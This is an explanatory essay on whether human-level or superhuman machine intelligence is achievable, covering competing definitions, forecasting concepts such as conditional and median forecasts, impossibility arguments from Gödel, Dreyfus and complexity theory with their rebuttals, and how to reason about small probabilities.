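# Is human-level or superhuman machine intelligence achievable now? The case for a low but real probability, and its rivals

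## What "achievable now" can mean, and how the chance is stated

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a computer system to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, from writing software and proving theorems to running a business or learning an unfamiliar trade. Researchers usually call a system with that ability an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a system far beyond the best people a superintelligence. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, but the idea had a poor reputation for long stretches after that. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that if you talked about building such machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". The mood had changed by 2026, when *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, described AGI as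 a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

Experts disagree widely about how likely it is that anyone can build AGI with present methods, or will build it soon. Published estimates range from well under 1% to above 50%, and some people think AGI already exists. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, attribute part of this spread to differing definitions. They also find that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data.

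### Four readings of "achievable"

"Human-level machine intelligence is achievable now" can mean at least four things:

- Possible in principle: physics permits a machine that does the full range of human intellectual work.
- Buildable now: a well-funded laboratory could make one with known methods and present hardware.
- Built by a deadline: somebody will in fact have made one by a stated date, such as the end of 2027.
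- Already here: such a machine is running today.

If the machine already exists, it can be built now, and if it can be built now, it is possible in principle. Neither inference holds in reverse. The claim that the machine will be built by some deadline neither follows from nor implies the claim that it can be built now. A laboratory might have everything it needs and never build the machine, because of the expense, the law or its own caution. Or somebody might discover a missing method in 2028 and build the machine by a 2030 deadline, although nobody could have built it in 2026.

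One person can therefore be nearly certain that AGI is possible in principle and still give it a 5% chance by a certain date. Suppose someone is 99% sure that physics permits AGI and thinks that, if it does, there is a 5% chance of anyone building it by the end of 2027. Their probability of AGI by that deadline is 0.99 × 0.05, or just under 5%. Their confidence about the physics sets only an upper limit on the forecast. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that AGI is possible and even likely, and that they were investing their careers in AI (Sanders worked at OpenAI), but they gave a probability of 0.4% for a demanding kind of AGI by 2043.

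"Built" can also mean different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these stages vary widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

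### Levels of ability

AGI is the loosest term in use. Musser separates two qualities that people tend to confuse when they use it, the breadth of a system's abilities and their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but not very good. Most definitions require both breadth and human-level performance, but they set that level differently. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Sarma and colleagues describe another definition, which borrows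 from the psychology of intelligence and scores systems across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and they ask when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Some older work uses the same term for a lower bar, which is doing most professions as well as a typical person.

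Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. They put human cost at $25 an hour, count robots among the necessary parts, and take the definition to require that the systems be in use on a large scale. This rules out a brilliant but very expensive machine, as well as a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

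Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, mostly avoid the word AGI and use narrower milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher, which concerns AI research only. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) gives a fuller definition, under which the system must be able to replace a company's whole coding staff and must also match the top human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and at selecting and learning from experiments.

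A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group's test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues instead describe a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people.

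The easiest of the group's three milestones is a superhuman AI researcher. Top-expert-dominating AI is harder because it covers nearly every field, and superintelligence is the hardest. AGI in the loose sense is easier than top-expert-dominating AI. HLMI and transformative AGI don't fit into this order because they add conditions about price and physical work. A superintelligence that cost a million dollars an hour and had no robots to direct would meet neither definition.

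| Term | Cost condition | Physical work | Must be in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Varies; at most five times human cost for the Forecasting Research Institute | Usually excluded | Varies |
| HLMI | Cheaper than human workers | Included, since it covers every task | No |
| Transformative AGI | Human cost or less | Included | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Must run on a small share of the company's computing power | Excluded | No |
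| Top-expert-dominating AI | Must do any tenth of the jobs on half of US computing power for AI | Excluded | No |
| Superintelligence | No price limit | Excluded | No |

### Credence, base rate, prior and median

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. One way to understand it is as the odds at which they would bet, so someone with a credence of 5% would regard odds of 19 to 1 against the claim as fair.

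Suppose a household is having its kitchen rebuilt and wonders whether the builders will finish within eight weeks. Ten neighbours have had similar work done, and three of those jobs were finished within that time. The base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, is therefore 30%. Knowing nothing else, the household takes 30% as its credence. This is its prior, the credence it holds before considering a given piece of evidence. In the second week the builders find rot under the floor, and the household lowers its credence to 10%.

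The household can also assign a probability to each possible finishing date. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the builders will be done by week twelve, then week twelve is its median forecast. The most likely week could still be week ten, with the median later because a few kitchens drag on for months.

Forecasts of AI have the same lopsided shape. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Quoting only the 2032 median leaves out both the chance of an early arrival and the long tail of later dates. Base rates are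 harder to apply to AI than to kitchens, because nobody has built an AGI before and people disagree about which past events resemble it.

A figure also needs the date it was given. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Those changes came within a few months, and larger ones followed in November.

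### Forecasts with an "if"

Many of the best-known figures are conditional: they give the chance of an event on the assumption that something else holds. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. A plain forecast makes no such assumption and has to allow for every way in which things might go. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs two further numbers, the chance of a slowdown and the chance that the machine arrives in spite of it:

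plain chance = (chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival despite it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives AGI a 60% chance by some date if nobody deliberately slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. Their unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. A person who expects governments to step in can therefore accept an alarming conditional forecast and still think AGI unlikely by that date. An alarming forecast is also a reason to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues published theirs together with a call for a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that timelines lengthen if companies or governments hold development back.

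A different sort of "if" affects the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked experts how likely it was that, before 2100, most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. It would be a mistake to report this as even odds of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives about 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039, and on a plain forecast the year of even odds falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The multiplication is only approximate, because it combines the medians of a group.)

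### Systems and opinions in late 2026

The strongest systems of late 2026 are descendants of the large language models behind the first chatbots. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks by writing and running code, often many at a time. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. The systems also moved Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. AI also does much of the work of AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude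 models, showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but they are not reliable on every such task. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

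Opinions on AGI range from the view that it is impossible to the view that it is already here. People who think it philosophically impossible in effect give it zero probability by any date. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the judges of the essay contest they had entered put it at roughly 10% to 45%. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but when a similar question asked about occupations instead of tasks, they didn't reach 50% until 2116. In September 2026, Goertzel told Musser that present systems still lack a creative spark, and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that they still lack efficient learning. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately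 slows down, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In the same month as Lifland and colleagues, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived with the language models of the day, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, or come close, with its model Astra.

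## The case that it cannot be done

Some critics put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at zero, or so close to zero that the deadline makes no difference, but they disagree about the obstacle. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve, and much of the scheme also applies to machines in general. A critic might hold that no computer program can do what a mind does, that such a program would take impossibly long to run, that nobody could find it by training on a feasible amount of data, or that thinking isn't computation at all. A good reply to one of these claims may not answer the others.

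### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no program can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both start from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could generate theorems. Suppose a formal system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence about numbers, usually called G, that is true but that the system cannot prove.

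The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some machine can prove everything that a human mathematician can prove, and nothing else.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so its output is the set of theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, it has a sentence G that is true and that the machine cannot prove.
4. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
5. The mathematician therefore knows something that the machine cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning works for any machine, so no machine is equal to the mathematician.

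The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But the argument assumes that F completely describes the mathematician's own powers of proof, and nobody knows that human reasoners are consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system for arithmetic on axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

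Lucas answered that people who find a contradiction in their beliefs withdraw something, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. But a programmer can also write a program that withdraws claims that conflict. Turing had noticed in 1947 that theorems of this sort restrict only machines that never make mistakes, and human mathematicians make plenty. Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994 by having a mathematician who is certain of their own soundness reason about the hypothesis "I am F". David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Gödel concluded, more cautiously than Lucas or Penrose, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems no human can solve, and he didn't claim to have proved which.

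Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that people can establish some mathematical truths that a given machine cannot, and hardly any job depends on certifying the consistency of one's own reasoning. Penrose also thinks that the brain does something physical that no standard computer can reproduce, but that would not rule out an artificial device that uses the same physics.

Mathematics has turned out to offer little evidence of a practical barrier. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in and checking the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he admits that he failed to imagine AI models would be finding the proofs themselves within five years. This shows that a machine can go a very long way in mathematics without the insight that Penrose thinks it lacks,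 though it doesn't refute Penrose, since a computer-checked proof stays inside a formal system.

### Skills and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in a 1965 report for RAND and extended his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most researchers were then trying to write intelligence down as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus objected that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. He argued that an experienced driver or chess player sees what the situation calls for, and that this ability depends on having a body, having needs, and being familiar with a world of ordinary objects and customs. If programmers try to state all that background as facts, they need further rules for deciding which facts are relevant, then rules for applying those rules, without end.

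Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, although a chess program beat him in 1967. But his argument applies to machines that follow rules written by programmers, whereas a modern neural network learns its skill from examples. Dreyfus later accepted that networks escape part of his objection. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared something like human bodies and concerns. This is a doubt about whether one method will work, which is a weaker claim than that machine intelligence is impossible.

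In 2000, the philosopher Jerry Fodor also argued that an intelligent system has to work out which of its beliefs a new event affects, and that this "frame problem" is computationally intractable in its general form. However, as Guerzhoy notes, Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve the problem exactly. If people manage with approximate answers, a machine might too.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broader claim that no computer can have human intelligence. They describe human intelligence as an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system in constant exchange with their surroundings. Computers can run only mathematical models, and they argue that nobody can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour, because it keeps changing, its parts interact in ways that no fixed set of equations captures,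 and records of its past are not a fair sample of its future.

The second step is plausible if the model has to be exact, since nobody can predict in detail what a person will say next week. But Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out another kind of theory that could succeed where current ones fail, and that perfection may be unnecessary or even unhelpful. Weather is also a complex system, but forecasts for the next few days are useful even though they can't predict every gust. People get by with rough models of one another. An AGI also doesn't need to copy any particular brain if it can do the same work by other means.

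The book's treatment of language shows how risky the inference is. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master human conversation, and a few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots may not have mastered it, but they hold long, useful conversations on almost any subject, and their makers built them without an exact model of a human speaker.

### A proof that learning is intractable

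In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that no one can make a thinking machine in practice. They don't dispute that one is possible in principle, because they accept that human thinking may be a form of computation.

They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as they like from a source of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. The engineer must use these examples to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to new situations in a human-like way. The required standard is very low. For a situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that would count as human-like. The program succeeds if

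chance of a human-like response ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If ten out of a thousand possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The term ε(n) is a small margin above that rate, where n is the size of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer's method may also fail on many attempts, as long as its chance of finding a suitable program shrinks no faster than that.

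The proof links this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard. The solver is given pairs, each made up of a string of bits x and a single bit y. The solver is promised that either a short, fast program predicts y from x every time or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the input.

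Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could feed it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. If a perfect predictor exists, the method will, after enough attempts, produce a program that clearly beats a coin toss. If none exists, every program it produces will be right about half the time. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such method can exist.

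Like nearly all results of this type, the proof depends on an unproved assumption. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. BPP is the class it can solve quickly if it may make random choices and occasionally err. Guerzhoy says arguments of this kind assume P ≠ NP and the closely related claim that BPP doesn't contain all of NP. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions.

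Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", something that looks like a mind but isn't one. In a preprint of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest add that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. When the paper came out in 2026, van Rooij repeated the main claim in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that technology companies "won't even be able to get close", even with astronomical resources.

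### Arbitrary data and human data

The main objection comes from Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce their problem, the examples come from human behaviour. In their formal proof, the examples may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, and the learning method has to work on all of them. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known in rough form since the 1980s. For instance, the examples could come from a cryptographic scrambling function designed so that nobody can work out the pattern from them, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

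Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves obeys the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have regularities that random dots lack. A learning method designed for such regularities, as image-recognition networks are, can do well on them while failing on arbitrary data. Similarly, the general problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions is hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two variables. A proof that the general problem is hard therefore doesn't establish whether a particular case is hard.

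Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, every step works as before, and the conclusion is that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, which machines learned to do in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones.

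Language models are a closer example. They predict the next word of human writing far better than chance on nearly any topic, and AI-by-Learning requires only a small advantage over chance. Van Rooij and Guest allow that machines may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", but writing about anything at all is hard to describe that way. They could reply, correctly, that text is only part of human behaviour and that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations get larger. But such a theorem does not establish the difficulty at the sizes people actually face, so it provides no basis for the comparison with the life of the sun.

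Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and then an argument that this behaviour is hard to learn even for a method well suited to it. One possible argument is that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy answers that human working memory is small, so people carry out such algorithms with pen and paper, and a record that includes their written steps may be much easier to learn from. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. That question remains open, but the proof gives little reason to lower one's estimate of the chance of human-level AI.

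### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about hard problems. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues also depends on an unproved conjecture about hard problems, which raises the question of whether that proof still holds.

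The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not remove the grounds for thinking that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the hypothesis was that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n. To count as fast in the sense that matters for P and NP, an algorithm's exponent could grow no faster than a multiple of log n. The new algorithm is much slower than that, so P ≠ NP and the related claim about BPP are as open as before. The grounds for thinking that Perfect-vs-Chance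 is hard depend on those two claims, which only a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would have refuted.

The algorithm also does not make any hard problem easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

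The refutation does matter to the argument in two smaller ways. First, P ≠ NP implies only that hard problems take longer than any fixed power of their size, which could still be manageable at moderate sizes. Getting from "intractable" to "astronomical" requires a stronger assumption about how fast the time grows, and ETH was the standard one. Second, the refutation shows that a widely believed conjecture can be false. Many able people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, which is one reason to believe P ≠ NP and was also a reason to believe ETH. But P ≠ NP has further support. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on Computational Complexity, points out that a fast algorithm for satisfying logical conditions would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and presents this as more persuasive than the failed attempts. ETH could be false without having that consequence.

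### The brain as an existence proof

A common reply to all claims of impossibility is that human-level intelligence already exists in a physical object, the brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. If the brain's abilities come from its physical workings, then no law of nature prevents matter from being arranged to do the full range of human intellectual work.

Guerzhoy turns this into a dilemma for people who think producing such a system is intractable. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced one. So either P = NP and the task was tractable, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP.

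Guerzhoy's own objection to van Rooij and colleagues suggests a third possibility, that evolution solved an easy case of a problem that is intractable in general. This would be consistent with P ≠ NP, but it would also mean that the general result doesn't prevent engineers from succeeding. The improbable option is also harder to dismiss than it looks. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so evolution's one success is weak evidence that the task is easy.

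The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, given that the mind depends on physical processes. Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues can all agree on that. Penrose would add that no digital computer can reproduce the brain's physics, and nobody has settled the matter by simulating a whole human brain. The brain's existence also doesn't tell engineers how to build such intelligence. Evolution produced it through enormous numbers of living creatures over hundreds of millions of years, and not by predicting text. So the brain's existence supports a high credence that AGI is possible in principle, but estimating the chance that engineers can build it with present methods, at a bearable cost or by a given date, requires other evidence.

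### Whether "AGI" names anything

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender reject the question itself. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they write that the term AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning" and doesn't refer to any particular technology that is about to appear. They point out that OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he had no short definition, and that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. They argue that this vagueness helps companies promise abundance, attract public money and avoid answering for what they do now.

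This is a fair criticism of many announcements. If a company can choose its definition after the event, its prediction that AGI is near has no clear meaning. But the same is true of a prediction that AGI will never come. Someone who thinks the word has no definite meaning should decline to give a probability, and has no more reason to say 0% than 50%. Knowing who gains from a forecast doesn't help either, since people can profit from saying true things.

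The usual remedy is to define the target before asking about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for instance, specifies which professionals a system must outperform, on what share of tasks, and at what maximum cost. Some may think this leaves out much of what matters about intelligence, and people will argue over borderline cases. Still, a system could clearly meet or clearly miss these conditions, and a forecaster who gives a very low probability then has to explain which condition will go unmet.

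## The difference between unlikely, negligible and ruled out

Someone can reject every proof that AGI is impossible, think it very unlikely, and still think the chance too large to ignore. People often confuse these claims, and go from "experts doubt it" to "it can't happen" to "nobody needs to plan for it".

The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, illustrates the difference. Within weeks, the chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 rose above 1%, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN). The network issues warnings at that level, and had never issued one before (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026). More observations soon showed that Earth was not in danger but left a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope measured its position more precisely,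 and NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact because the asteroid should pass 21,200 kilometres from the surface. These probabilities changed only because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path.

An event is unlikely if its probability is low, as with the asteroid's 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. It is ruled out if a proof or a well-tested law shows that it can't happen. In the asteroid's case, the law of gravity and good measurements ruled out an impact. Whether a chance is negligible depends on what is at stake and what it would cost to act. Most people could ignore a 4.3% chance of the asteroid making a new crater on the Moon, but not a 4.3% chance of it hitting a city.

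Nobody has ruled out AGI in this sense, because no law makes it impossible the way the conservation of energy makes perpetual-motion machines impossible. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual-motion machine because of that law, without finding the fault in the drawings.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a scientist argues carefully that the chance of some event X is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of X given that the argument is sound. The scientist may have made a mistake, so a reader who wants the chance of X itself has to allow for that.

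X can happen in two ways that don't overlap: the argument is sound and X happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and X happens. The chance of two things both being true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Adding the two cases gives

P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if flawed) × P(flawed)

Say the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and X has a 10% chance of happening if it is. Then

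P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The reader should give X a chance of about one in a thousand, a thousand times the scientist's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change even if the scientist had said one in a trillion. The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. If the scientist had said 10% and the chance given a flaw were 30%, the total would be 10.2%.

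The correction can also lower a figure. Someone with an argument that AGI is 99.9% certain by some date should usually adopt a lower probability, because most ways the argument could fail would make AGI less certain.

Ord and colleagues put a lower bound on how often arguments are flawed by citing an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate is higher in their view because many mistakes never lead to a retraction. They also distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb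 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. If an argument's theory, model and calculations each have a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has about a 97% chance.

Particle colliders provide a more extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study of how courts might assess such dangers, records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable. An earlier safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. Two other researchers did find a mistake after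 the collider had been running for five years, but their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X if flawed) needs its own estimate, which is usually the hardest of the numbers to supply.

The formula also applies to arguments that AGI is impossible. Someone might be 90% sure that one of them is sound, and otherwise give AGI a 20% chance by some date. The first term is zero, because the argument, if sound, rules out AGI. The second term is 0.2 × 0.1, so this person's forecast should be 2%. To bring it down to one in a million, they would have to put the chance of a flaw at one in 200,000, and hardly any argument in philosophy deserves that much trust.

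A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the forecast in this example falls to 0.2%. But arguments often share a weakness. Neither Fodor's frame problem nor the proof by van Rooij and colleagues supports the conclusion if human thinking is a manageable special case of a problem that is intractable in general.

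### Why a credence should not be zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice never to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, in which he asked its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

The reason lies in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a credence in the light of evidence:

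new credence in X = old credence in X × (chance of the evidence if X is true ÷ overall chance of the evidence)

Bayesian updating multiplies the old credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero whatever is observed. Lindley's example was the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese. He thought people should give it a small chance, perhaps one in a million, since otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change their minds. A person who starts at one in a million, and then sees evidence a million times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, ends up at about 50%.

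The exception for logic is narrower in practice than it sounds, because people make mistakes about logic too. Frege thought his axioms were evident, but they turned out to be inconsistent. Anyone who had assigned zero probability to the exponential time hypothesis being false could not have consistently accepted its refutation in October 2026, even with a computer-checked proof.

Cromwell's rule doesn't require anyone to give AGI a substantial chance, since one in a trillion would satisfy it. It only excludes the claim that no possible evidence should count. "Ruled out" is therefore best understood as "so improbable, on such well-tested grounds, that the remaining doubt doesn't affect anything we do", as when astronomers round the chance of a lunar impact to zero.

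### "Serious possibility" and other phrases

Most people state probabilities in words, and different people take the same words to mean different odds. Sherman Kent, who worked on the Central Intelligence Agency's national estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

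Kent proposed a table that tied a few phrases to numbers. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take 5. He wanted to keep "possible" for events to which nobody could assign odds, and to ban phrases like "distinctly possible". Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. But Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of intelligence readers that supports Kent's worry. The readers broadly agreed about "probable" and its near equivalents, but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

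American intelligence agencies now have an official scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets it out in a directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015):

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
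| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

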